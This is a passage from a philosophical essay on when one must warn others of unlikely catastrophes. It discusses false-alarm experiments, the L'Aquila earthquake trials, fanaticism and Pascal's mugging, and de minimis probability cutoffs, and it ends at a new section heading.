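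Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested this more directly. Their players went through 100 rounds in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. Some players saw the probability of the loss, some got only a recommendation, and others got both. When the cost was 75 tokens, most players gambled unless persuaded not to. In the rounds where they ought to have paid, players who saw only the probability paid 88% of the time, against 62% for those who got only the recommendation and 82% for those who got both. False alarms made players less likely to follow the next recommendation to change course. Stating the probability reduced this effect but didn't remove it. In a second study, players learned how the experimenters had worked out the recommendation, but this was no real substitute for giving them the probability.

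Stating the probability should help preserve trust after a false alarm. Suppose the residents below the dam think it equally likely that the engineer's estimates of 1 in 100 are accurate and that her warnings are baseless, so that none of the dams she reports will ever fail. If the first dam holds, their confidence in her should fall from 50% to 49.7%. After a hundred such warnings about different dams and no failures, it should still be about 27%. If she had said the first dam was certain to fail, they could have dismissed her estimates once it held. When she gives no number, they have to guess how sure she was, and a siren suggests that she was very sure.

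Real audiences may not reason like this. In Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers hear a boy say that there is a 5% chance of a wolf, find no wolf, and conclude that he was wrong. A reader's comment distinguishes this boy from one who shouts "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance is above 5%. The villagers have misunderstood the first boy, but they might reasonably start to ignore the second, as people ignore car alarms. This suggests that a disclosure of the probability can remain credible through many more uneventful days than an alarm can.

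A low number can also weaken a warning. In an earlier version of the road-salting task, students who saw a chance of freezing just above the threshold, such as 20%, salted less often than students who saw only the expected temperature, apparently because they thought 20% was too low to bother about. Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023), in *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, asked people how credible they found a doctor who gives a cancer patient a 92% or a 9% chance of dying within five years. As the title suggests, a low figure seems to make the speaker somewhat less credible even before the outcome is known. People may make the opposite error with very frightening harms. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* offers evidence that people then fail to distinguish high probabilities from low ones, so some of the engineer's listeners might hear only "the dam could kill you".

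Going by these experiments, it is best to give the probability and also say what to do about it. In LeClerc's road-salting task, students given both made better decisions than students given a plain forecast. But the probabilities in these experiments were all far higher than the ones that matter for most catastrophes. Bolton and Katok's players faced a loss in half of all rounds on average. They also had a hundred rounds to learn how much weight to give a probability, while a town may hear one warning of a catastrophe in a generation.

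For the same reason, it is hard to use a track record to judge someone who warns of catastrophe. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* proposes scoring people on many predictions instead of denouncing them for one. This would work well for frost forecasts but badly for warnings about the end of the world, because nobody will ever see such a warning proved right. As David Rode says in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), an article about his research with Paul Fischbeck, "Truly apocalyptic forecasts can only ever be observed in their failure." Listeners can still check the forecaster's reasoning and her predictions of smaller events.

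### What warners are afraid of

A false alarm harms the warner as well as the people who hear it, because others blame her for it. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants on whether the fear of blame keeps people quiet about unlikely disasters.

In Study 1, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years and kill millions of people. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm, but the money would be wasted if the virus never emerged. Even if the virus would kill only one million people, the vaccine would save an expected 50,000 lives at $200,000 each, which is cheap by the standards of most rich countries. Half of the participants could only warn publicly, while the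 others could warn anonymously. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average willingness to warn was 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. The public group was also much more worried about blame (4.12 against 2.90).

Study 2a examined whether this fear is worse for unlikely harms. Its 539 American participants planned to warn about a storm. Some were told that it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and the others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected harm was nearly the same. They said how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. Willingness was higher for the unlikely storm (3.67 against 3.24), and so was the fear of blame (4.39 against 3.65). But the unlikely storm was also a hundred times deadlier, and a claim that 100 million people could die may sound alarmist at any probability, so the study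 can't show that the low probability alone made the difference.

In Study 4, 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences were asked to imagine warning society and the government about two risks from advanced AI, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but moderate. They were told to treat both as equally important to prepare for. They worried more about criticism for warning of the unlikely risk (3.56, against 2.96 for the likely one).

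Would-be warners seem right to worry about false alarms. Caviola and colleagues found that people judge a warning less justified when the harm doesn't occur, even if the warner had the same evidence either way. Judges and lawyers also showed this outcome bias, even though courts are supposed to ask what a person should have concluded at the time. People blamed a warner less, and trusted her more, if she had stated how unlikely the harm was. They were also much more willing to warn when someone else had already done so. The first person to speak therefore takes the greatest risk, and in a simulation a few confident warners could prompt many others to warn.

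All this comes from a working paper. Caviola's own publication list still gave no journal for it in May 2026.

The main limitation is that the participants only said what they would do. Study 1 randomly assigned people to warn publicly or anonymously, so it is good evidence that publicity makes people less inclined to say they would warn, but it can't show how many real experts have kept quiet about a real virus. Participants in Study 2a didn't actually give up a quarter of a month's income, and people offer more when they don't have to pay. Real experts may also have legal duties, or colleagues who would hear of their silence. The researchers told participants in Study 1 that decision-makers would take the warning seriously whether or not it was anonymous, which may not hold for an unsigned letter predicting millions of deaths. Even the public warners averaged above the middle of the scale,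 so most of the fear that the studies found would make people hesitate but not necessarily stop them from warning.

Still, whatever the surveys show, engineers have an incentive to stay silent. An engineer who warns of a 1 in 100 risk has a 99% chance of looking foolish, and the same chance of never being asked what she knew if she says nothing. This helps explain her silence but does little to excuse it. Her embarrassment counts when we ask how much a duty can demand of her, but 100 expected deaths (a 1 in 100 chance of losing all 10,000 residents) far outweigh it. The prospect of embarrassment does give her employer a reason to ask every inspector for a written estimate each year, so that reporting a small risk is a routine part of the job.

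### Can the warner simply report the number?

If stating the probability helps listeners and protects the warner, she might not need a threshold for deciding when to warn. She could say "1 in 100" and leave the town to decide what to do. Philosophers of science have argued about a very similar proposal since the 1950s.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that scientists can't keep ethics out of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable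 chain reaction.

Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let other people act on them, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. One of his reasons was that the same hypothesis matters to different people in different ways. A doctor deciding whether to give a polio vaccine to a child needs to be surer that it is safe than a vet treating a monkey, so a scientist who simply declares it safe can't serve both.

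Rudner anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 in 100 has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 1 in 100. Jeffrey denied this, because being fairly confident of something isn't the same as accepting a claim about one's own confidence. Jeffrey seems right about what goes on in the scientist's head, but a warner has to tell other people the figure, and she can do harm if it is badly wrong.

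Heather Douglas (2000) gave a better answer to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, arguing that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. Her main example was research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. Pathologists had examined slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and recorded which ones showed tumours. Later experts got different counts from the same slides because some were borderline. Counting every borderline slide as a tumour tends to make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and counting none of them tends to make it look safer. Either choice affects the final figure, and someone who sees only that figure can't tell which choice the pathologist made.

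The engineer has the same problem with her gauges. Suppose some readings could indicate either a leak or a faulty sensor. If she counts them as leaks, she estimates the chance of failure at 1 in 50, and if she discards them, at 1 in 500. In the earlier example, evacuating the town was better than sending a report only when the chance was above about 1 in 200. So how she treats a few doubtful readings may determine whether 10,000 people should leave their homes, even if she thinks she is only reporting a number.

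She can deal with some of this by reporting both figures and explaining the doubtful readings, which is much better than picking one figure. But she can't list every choice she made, because the report would be unreadable. She also has to choose which hazards to mention. Every dam has some chance of failing, and if she sent the town a probability for each hairline crack, residents would miss the one that mattered. At midnight there may be no time for a report. A siren can't convey a probability, and people who have just woken up need to know whether to leave.

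An engineer who reports "1 in 100" no longer has to decide whether the dam is "unsafe". Jeffrey was right that this is a gain, since a nursing home and a young couple with a car can each decide for themselves. But she still has to set a threshold for which hazards are worth reporting and decide how to treat the doubtful evidence.

The engineer still may not change the number to get the result she wants. In her later book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas says that values can help decide how much evidence is enough but can't replace evidence. An engineer may count a doubtful reading as a leak because missing a leak would be worse than raising a false alarm, provided she says she has done so. If she writes "1 in 10" because she thinks nobody will leave for 1 in 100, she is lying to the town, and the town would be right to stop believing her after a few such reports.

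### L'Aquila

People who fear raising a false alarm can make the opposite mistake and tell the public there is nothing to fear. In early 2009, small tremors repeatedly shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, predicted a large earthquake from radon gas measurements, a method seismologists don't consider reliable. Officials reported him to the police for spreading alarm. On 31 March, the national Civil Protection Department brought leading experts to L'Aquila for a meeting. The department's head, Guido Bertolaso, had described the meeting in a recorded phone call as a media operation to calm people down.

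At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term, though nobody could rule one out. But Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told a television reporter that according to the scientists there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. He also agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. His statement was too reassuring, and its science was wrong. A magnitude 6 earthquake releases about a thousand times as much energy as a magnitude 4, so a few months of small tremors hardly reduce the energy available for a large earthquake.

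A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck L'Aquila in the early hours of 6 April and killed more than 300 people. Many families in the city customarily went outside after a tremor and stayed out. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, told the journalist Stephen Hall that his father had always taken the family out (*Scientists on trial*, Nature, 2011). Two smaller shocks came first that night, and Vittorini stayed indoors with his wife and daughter, who both died.

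In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. The prosecution accused them of false reassurance, not of failing to predict the earthquake, which many scientists abroad protested was impossible. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that result in 2015.

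Evacuating the city still may not have been justified. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) compared the costs and benefits in *Are short-term evacuations warranted?* and concluded that evacuation is rarely worth its cost in such a situation, though precautions for the weakest buildings might be. But residents who went outside after a tremor lost only some sleep, so going out was worthwhile even if a large earthquake was very unlikely. De Bernardinis presented a small probability as zero, and some residents gave up a precaution that they would have taken if he had said nothing. Boschi's sentence would have been a good disclosure if someone had read it out on television.

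## Must one warn of a possible extinction however unlikely it is?

If the possible harm is human extinction, it is hard to see when anyone could treat a small chance as zero, as De Bernardinis did in L'Aquila. The engineer's formula sets the warning threshold at the cost of the warning divided by the harm it would avert, *c* / (*s* × *L*), so a harm as large as extinction makes the threshold tiny.

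Suppose an alarm about a possible cause of extinction would be as bad as 5 deaths, the same as the evacuation of the town. One person's warning is unlikely to save humanity, so let *s*, the chance that the warning prevents an extinction that would otherwise happen, be 0.0001. With 8 billion lives at stake, the threshold is 5 / (0.0001 × 8 billion), or about 6 in a million. This is low but not outlandish, since California requires cancer warnings at a risk of 10 in a million.

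The threshold falls much further if the harm includes all the people who would never be born. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that humanity could thrive on Earth for another billion years, in which case reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one per cent might be a hundred times as important as saving a million lives. That implies about 10¹⁶ future lives, which lowers the threshold for the same alarm to 5 in a trillion. The threshold is even lower for a disclosure that works as well as the alarm but only gives the warner an awkward afternoon, which we earlier counted as a millionth of a death.

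| Lives at stake | Threshold for an alarm as bad as 5 deaths | Threshold for a disclosure that costs an afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | about 6 in a million | about 1 in 800 billion |
| 10¹⁶ | 5 in a trillion | 1 in a billion billion |

Even 10¹⁶ lives may be too low an estimate. Bostrom has also estimated that a civilisation spread among the stars could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives in digital form.

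### The argument for warning of almost anything

These figures suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Someone who can avert a large expected harm by warning others, at a much smaller cost, has a duty to warn them.
2. Extinction would be a harm on the scale of 10¹⁶ lives, because no later generation would exist.
3. A warning about a possible cause of extinction has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing it.
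4. For almost any story about how humanity might end, the evidence supports a probability well above 5 in a trillion.

If all four are true, people have a duty to raise the alarm about almost every speculative scenario they come across. Suppose the engineer gets a letter from a stranger who believes that refilling her reservoir will crack the Earth's crust and kill everyone. She thinks this is nonsense, but to put the probability below 5 in a trillion, she would have to expect to be wrong fewer than five times if she dismissed a trillion equally silly letters, and hardly anyone can claim to be that reliable about anything.

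Bostrom showed where this kind of reasoning can lead in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something worth far more. Pascal thinks he is almost certainly lying, so the mugger claims to have magical powers and keeps raising the reward. If Pascal sees a 1 in a quadrillion chance that the man can give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, his expected gain is 1,000 days. Pascal maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

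A stranger could get the engineer to issue a warning in the same way. He tells her that humanity will die out unless she sounds the siren tonight, and if she doubts him, he claims that more future lives are at stake. (Her credence may fall as his numbers rise, a possibility discussed later.) It seems absurd that she should wake 10,000 people just because a stranger names a large enough number.

Philosophers call the view behind such conclusions fanaticism. On this view, any sure good, however great, is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently greater good. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also describes a negative version, on which any sure loss is better than some tiny chance of a sufficiently greater loss. This version is closer to the problem of warnings. The extinction argument doesn't strictly depend on either version, because 10¹⁶ is finite and gives a definite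 threshold. But most people who reject the argument probably do so because it seems fanatical, so it matters whether fanaticism is a mistake.

### Small steps to a fanatical conclusion

The obvious objection to fanaticism is that it is absurd. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study it cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These mistakes are a good reason for caution, but they consist mainly of ignoring chances of about 1%. They don't show that ignoring a chance of 1 in a trillion would be a mistake.

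Wilkinson's better reply is the continuum argument, which Beckstead and Thomas also develop in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. It moves from a sensible choice to a fanatical one by steps that each look like an improvement. In the version below, each option saves 1,000 times as many people as the one before if it succeeds, but its chance of success is a tenth lower.

| Step | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds |
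|---|---|---|
| 0 | certain | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 81% | 1 million |
| 3 | 73% | 1 billion |
| 44 | just under 1 in 100 | 10¹³² |
| 263 | just under 1 in a trillion | 10⁷⁸⁹ |

A 90% chance of saving 1,000 people seems better than saving one person for certain. An 81% chance of saving a million seems better still, and there is no obvious point to stop. If each option is better than the one before it, and "better than" is transitive, then a chance of less than 1 in a trillion of saving 10⁷⁸⁹ people is better than saving one person for certain. Wilkinson's own steps are even easier to accept, because each cuts the chance of success by only one part in a million. He needs nearly 28 million of them to get below 1 in a trillion.

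Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of risk has at least one of three unattractive features. "Reckless" theories accept the whole series. "Timid" theories reject at least one step, and so let someone pass up any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Other theories deny that "better than" is transitive, so each option can be better than the one before it without the final option being better than the first.

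Wilkinson argues that timidity has awkward consequences, though it may look like the least bad of these options and he grants that refusing a step might seem a minor flaw. Suppose someone prefers a 1 in a million chance of saving some vast number of people to saving one person for certain, but wouldn't give up 1,000 certain rescues for a 1 in a million chance of saving any number. Multiplying the number of lives on both sides of the first choice by 1,000 would then reverse her preference, although nothing else has changed. If her cutoff probability is instead the same whatever the sure good is, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that she wouldn't give up the higher chance of saving one life for the lower chance of saving any number, however large.

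However, the continuum argument supports the extinction calculation less than it seems to, because it needs an unlimited supply of lives. There are only 8 billion people to save, and step 4 would already require a trillion. Even 10¹⁶ lives would be too few by step 6, when the chance of success is still 53%. Smaller increases in the number saved would allow more steps, but to reach a chance of 1 in a trillion before using up 10¹⁶ lives, each step could save only about 15% more people while cutting the chance of success by a tenth. Someone who already goes by expected harm will accept that trade, but it isn't obviously a good one to anybody else.

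### The captain and the two islands

Kowalczyk's argument for fanaticism about rescues uses very small numbers. A volcano threatens two islands, and the captain of the only rescue boat has time to go to just one. One person lives on the small island, which the boat can certainly reach. Four people live on the large island, but the sea around it is usually rough, so the boat has only a 1 in 3 chance of getting there. Heading for the small island saves one person, while heading for the large island saves one and a third on average.

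Suppose the captain has lost the address book, so any of the five people could be the one on the small island. Each person has a 1 in 5 chance of being there, so heading for it gives each a 3/15 chance of survival. Each has a 4 in 5 chance of being on the large island, which the boat reaches a third of the time, so heading there gives each a 4/15 chance. Each person is therefore more likely to survive if the captain heads for the large island, which is surely better. But losing the address book doesn't change how many people either trip would save, so heading for the large island must have been better all along.

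Kowalczyk derives this from four principles about rescues:

- An option is better if it gives every affected person a greater chance of being saved (the greater-chance principle).
- Saving some number of people is as good as saving the same number of other people (impartiality).
- Two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every possible state of the world (statewise indifference).
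- If one option is at least as good as another, which is at least as good as a third, then it is at least as good as the third (transitivity).

The greater-chance principle favours the large island when the captain has lost the address book and doesn't know who lives where. By impartiality, it doesn't matter who is on which island, so each trip is as good with the address book as without it, whether the sea is calm or rough. Statewise indifference then implies that each trip as a whole is equally good in the two cases. By transitivity, the large island is better even when the captain knows who lives where.

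The same reasoning works for any numbers. If *n* people are on the small island, *m* are on the large one and the boat has a chance *p* of reaching the large one, then heading for the large island is better whenever *p* × *m* is greater than *n*. If that chance were 1 in a trillion, it would be better to abandon one person who could certainly be rescued if more than a trillion people lived on the large island.

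This argument is strong because it assumes little. Each of the five people gets a better chance of staying alive, and none has to trade a likely benefit for a larger but unlikely one. Even someone who ignores small probabilities in her own life could accept that. The argument also does not assume utilitarianism, and Kowalczyk shows that it is compatible with a view that gives absolute priority to the worst-off.

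However, it supports only part of the extinction calculation. Everyone in a rescue case already exists and will either live or die, so the large island can hold at most 8 billion people. If an alarm causes 5 deaths, it needs about a 6 in 10 billion chance of saving everyone. That is the earlier threshold of 6 in a million multiplied by the 1 in 10,000 chance that the warning works. The threshold of 5 in a trillion depends on people who would never be born, and the island case provides no evidence about them.

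Kowalczyk also concludes only that going to the large island is better, not that the captain must go there. To establish a duty, he would need a version of transitivity for what people ought to do, which is more controversial. A contractualist who judges claims by each person's prospects could accept that the large island is better but deny that the captain has to go there. If the captain knows who lives where, the person on the small island has a claim to certain rescue, while each of the others has a claim to only a 1 in 3 chance. The captain's duty would then depend on whether he had kept the address book. That is as hard to believe as the hostages' claims changing when their glass boxes become opaque in Rüger's example.

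### A tiny probability or a tiny difference

In the cases discussed so far, the disaster itself is very unlikely. But a warner may also face a fairly likely disaster that her warning would make only slightly less likely. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, thinks that almost every practical case is of this kind. A voter's candidate has perhaps an even chance of winning without her vote, and her vote raises that chance very slightly. Similarly, someone who works to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic usually makes a small difference to a risk that is substantial anyway.

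Suppose the stranger's letter about the reservoir has a 1 in a billion chance of being right, and that if it is, the engineer has a 1 in 10 chance of saving humanity by passing it on. Suppose also that a new virus has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone, and that if it would, she has a 1 in a billion chance of preventing this by speaking up. In both cases she has a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving everyone, so the formula treats them alike. But a person who ignores improbable hazards can dismiss only the letter, because the danger from the virus is not improbable. To ignore the virus too, she would have to say that speaking up changes the probability of extinction too little to matter.

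The rule that Tarsney calls anti-fanaticism would excuse her in both cases. It says that there is some sure gain and some small probability such that it is always rational to prefer the gain to shifting that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart the two outcomes are. He proves that this rule conflicts with three principles that are very hard to deny: preferences shouldn't be circular, a person should prefer the better of two guaranteed outcomes, and for any outcome there could be a better one and a worse one.

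The example below shows how the conflict arises. It gives the number of towns saved in each of three equally likely cases. Each trade adds one town to every case, then subtracts four from one of them.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Few people would make such trades when the loss has a 1 in 3 chance of happening. But suppose there are a million equally likely cases, and each trade gives up 1,000,001 towns in only one of them, a different one each time. An official who would always rather save one more town for certain than avoid a 1 in a million chance of a loss, however large, would make every trade. After a million trades, he would have gone from saving 1,000,001 towns for certain to saving 1,000,000 for certain. He prefers the first outcome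 to the second, so his preferences are circular.

Tarsney admits that such circles can be very long. Someone who ignores only differences below 1 in a quadrillion would need a quadrillion trades to complete one, so Tarsney doesn't entirely rule out tolerating them. But one person needn't make all the trades. A million officials could each decide that a small, certain saving matters more than a 1 in a million risk, and together they would leave everyone worse off. This makes it risky for a warner to excuse her silence by saying that one voice makes hardly any difference.

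Some economists avoid fanaticism by putting a ceiling on how much an outcome can count, however many lives it contains. This works when the choice is between a sure good and a tiny chance of a better outcome, because the better outcome can't be good enough to make up for its low probability. It can fail when the choice is between a sure good and a tiny increase in the probability of a great outcome that is already likely. If humanity will probably survive and have a very good future, the value of the world is already close to the ceiling, and saving one more life adds almost nothing. Extinction would still destroy nearly all of that value, so even a tiny reduction in its probability can count for more than saving a life.

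Tarsney himself suggests that reason requires neither the fanatical preference nor its opposite. A person may have no preference between saving a town and slightly reducing the risk of extinction, without regarding them as equally good. She can keep choosing the town, as long as she treats her earlier choices as commitments and stops before the trade that would leave her with a certain loss. He says the only reason he has given to prefer this position to fanaticism is that fanaticism is counterintuitive, and he is writing about rational preferences, not moral duties. But if the position carries over to warnings, the engineer may either pass on the stranger's letter or throw it away. Most people would probably take a similar view of someone who spends her weekends warning of a very remote danger. They would find her eccentric but wouldn't think everyone else had a duty to join her.

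### Distant galaxies and endless lotteries

Anyone can escape the continuum argument by rejecting one of its steps, so Beckstead and Thomas defend the steps separately, with an argument that Russell examines. Suppose we can have either a 90% chance of saving 999 people or a 10% chance of saving one, and the second option would succeed exactly when the first would fail. The first option is plainly better. Now add a person in a distant galaxy whom we can't affect, and who will live in exactly the cases where the first option would succeed. Counting everyone, the first option gives a 90% chance that 1,000 people live, and the second guarantees that one person lives, either here or in the distant galaxy. Someone we can't affect shouldn't change which option is better. So a 90% chance for 1,000 people is better than a certainty for one, which is the first step in the series.

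Russell objects that this argument can't be sound, because the principle that distant events don't matter leads to contradictions. Wilkinson gives a simple version of the problem in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. It involves a lottery in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The lottery saves 2 people if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on without limit. Before the lottery starts, someone tosses an extra coin. Running the lottery only if the extra coin lands heads is just as good as running it only if the coin lands tails.

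Now suppose that a distant galaxy will run the same lottery, with the same tosses, if the extra coin lands heads. Across both places, the "tails" option always runs exactly one lottery. The "heads" option runs two if the coin lands heads, saving twice as many people as one lottery would, and none if it lands tails, saving nobody.

| Probability | "Heads" option | "Tails" option |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
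| 1/4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 16 |

The rows continue this way forever. The "tails" option is now clearly better, because it is better in the first row and equal to the other option in every other row. So a lottery in another galaxy, which we can't affect, has changed which option is better.

Wilkinson concedes that the original argument fails. He replaces its principle with a weaker one, on which distant events don't matter as long as they are statistically independent of the choice. The two lotteries break this condition because they depend on the same coins, but events in ancient Egypt meet it because they are independent of what the engineer decides tonight. The weaker principle still leads to fanaticism if we are uncertain enough about the distant past, because the option with a tiny chance of a vast gain is then at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given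 total of value, and more likely to reach some totals.

The repaired argument avoids Russell's contradiction, but Wilkinson points out that it supports almost every conclusion of expected value theory, including the rejection of nearly all caution about risk. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to save one person for certain rather than take a 50% chance of saving slightly more than two therefore has a reason to doubt the weaker principle, though Wilkinson still finds it compelling.

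Kowalczyk's principles also conflict when there could be infinitely many people. He describes an endless row of people in danger and two ways of helping them. Both save one person with probability 1/3, two with probability 2/9, four with probability 4/27 and so on, so they seem equally good. But the first always starts at the front of the row, while the second saves people further along, so everyone has a better chance of survival under the first. The person at the front is certain to survive under the first and certain to die under the second. Kowalczyk replies that there may be no fact about which principle to give up in infinite cases, and that fanaticism is true whichever one we drop.

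Russell thinks a warner can't ignore these problems on the grounds that no real lottery is endless and that, as Broome pointed out, humanity is finite. His reason is that the universe might contain infinitely many possibilities that we ought to take seriously. He also thinks it is too early to be confident whether fanaticism is true, because the most general principles count against it and restricted versions of the same principles support it. That seems right, though it is an uncomfortable position for someone who has to decide about an actual hazard.

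### Where the duty can be resisted

The engineer can deal with the stranger's letter without settling whether fanaticism is true, because the argument for warning of almost anything has other weak points.

The calculation treated the harm of warning as 5 deaths, but the engineer and her listeners have limited time, so a warning about the letter would also take time away from warnings about other things. Suppose she has evidence that a new virus has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake and the same 1 in 10,000 chance of success, warning of the virus would save a billion lives in expectation. Warning about the letter, with its 5 in a trillion chance of extinction, would save five. Even someone willing to act on tiny probabilities should therefore ignore the letter and warn of the virus. Expected-harm reasoning doesn't require her to warn of every speculative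 danger, only to spend her time on the warnings that would save the most lives in expectation.

This doesn't deal with a stranger who can name any number he likes. If he writes that 10⁵² future lives are at stake, his letter easily outweighs the virus, unless the virus threatens those lives as well. He can outweigh every other hazard because the second premise counts everyone who would never be born as a victim of extinction.

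That premise is open to doubt as part of a duty to warn. The duty to prevent harm is owed to the people who would otherwise suffer it, and it is controversial whether never existing can harm someone. A person can believe that a long future for humanity would be wonderful and have a strong reason to protect it without owing rescue to anyone who won't be born. If the duty covers only people alive now, the largest possible catastrophe kills 8 billion people, and the threshold for the costly alarm returns to 6 in a million, however many future people extinction would prevent from existing.

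The death of everyone seems far worse than the death of almost everyone, and the obvious explanation is that only the first destroys the future. Even if it is worse, Kowalczyk's limit applies, because people don't always have a duty to bring about the better outcome, and it applies with particular force when an alarm would itself kill people. Kowalczyk's captain only chooses whom to save, whereas an engineer who orders an evacuation may cause deaths on the roads, and many people think that causing a death requires a stronger justification than failing to prevent one.

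The fourth premise is also less secure than it looks, because nobody can measure probabilities this small. Kowalczyk imagines a reliable expert who says a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. Even if the expert's margin of error is only 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so the donor can't tell whether the donation is better than saving one life for certain. This uncertainty explains why a sensible person might hesitate even if fanaticism is true, but it doesn't justify refusing, because if every figure in that range is equally likely, the donation still saves 1.25 lives on average. To justify ignoring the letter because of its probability alone, the engineer would need a probability cutoff or a test of what counts as evidence.

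Even so, one must warn of some improbable extinctions. Suppose the engineer alone has evidence that supports a 1 in 100,000 chance that everyone alive will die, and she could report it in an afternoon. If her report had a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the disaster, it would save 8 lives in expectation, without counting future people, so she would have to make it.

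## Can very small probabilities be set aside?

The engineer needs a rule that lets her dismiss absurd warnings, such as the stranger's letter about the reservoir cracking the Earth's crust, without excusing her from reporting real evidence of a catastrophe, such as the damp patch. She could ignore any harm whose probability falls below a fixed number, or any claim whose evidence is too poor.

### Choosing a number

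A de minimis cutoff is a probability below which a person may ignore a possible harm, however large it is. The name comes from the legal maxim that the law doesn't concern itself with trifles. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) mentions several cutoffs proposed by philosophers and mathematicians. Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 in 1777, and Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768 in 1785. Both based their figures on everyday risks that people routinely neglect. The philosopher Bradley Monton has more recently suggested 1 in two quadrillion.

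Regulators use cutoffs too. Matthew Adler's *Why De Minimis?* (2007) describes a common American cutoff, under which agencies disregard a lifetime cancer risk below 1 in a million. Other rules cover natural hazards only up to the "100-year flood" (a 1 in 100 chance in any year) or the "475-year earthquake" (a 1 in 475 chance).

Suppose the engineer has evidence of a 1 in 100,000 chance that everyone will die, and the stranger's letter has a 1 in a billion chance of being right. The engineer ought to report her evidence if doing so takes only an afternoon. The cutoffs would treat the two cases as follows.

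| Cutoff | The 1 in 100,000 chance | The letter |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | ignore | ignore |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | count | ignore |
| Cancer rules: 1 in a million | count | ignore |
| Monton: 1 in two quadrillion | count | count |

Buffon's cutoff would excuse her from a report she ought to make, and Monton's is too low to let her set the letter aside. The two cutoffs in between give the right answers, but only because of the figures in the example. If the evidence supported a 1 in 2 million chance of extinction, and her report had a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing it, the report would save 0.4 lives in expectation. That is still far more than an afternoon is worth, yet the cancer cutoff would let her say nothing.

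If the engineer follows her formula, she already withholds any warning that she expects to do more harm than good. A cutoff changes her decision only when she expects the warning to do more good than harm, so anyone who proposes a cutoff has to explain why she may stay silent in those cases.

The regulators' figures don't provide that explanation. The cancer cutoff was designed for one person's risk over a lifetime, which is very different from the risk of everyone dying at once. The flood rule isn't about small probabilities, because someone who lives in the same house for 50 years has about a 40% chance of seeing a flood worse than the 100-year one.

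Some risk managers set the cutoff by the background risk that people face in daily life. Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, reports the objection that background risks vary from place to place and that people don't always ignore them. Most drivers, for instance, wear seat belts. It is also hard to say what the everyday risk of extinction is, or why people should accept it.

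Barrett agrees that an exact cutoff such as 1 in 144,768 is ridiculous, but he thinks a vague one is fine. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, or how many seconds a parent may look away from a child before it counts as negligence, but heaps and negligent parents clearly exist. Similarly, some probabilities may be clearly negligible even though no small reduction ever seems to make a probability negligible. He gives the same answer to the argument that moves by small steps from a sensible choice to a fanatical one. Each step looks like an improvement, just as removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, but we can't conclude that all the steps together are an improvement.

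Vagueness does make a cutoff less arbitrary. It doesn't help with a different problem, which is deciding what the probability is a probability of.

### Twenty ways for a dam to fail

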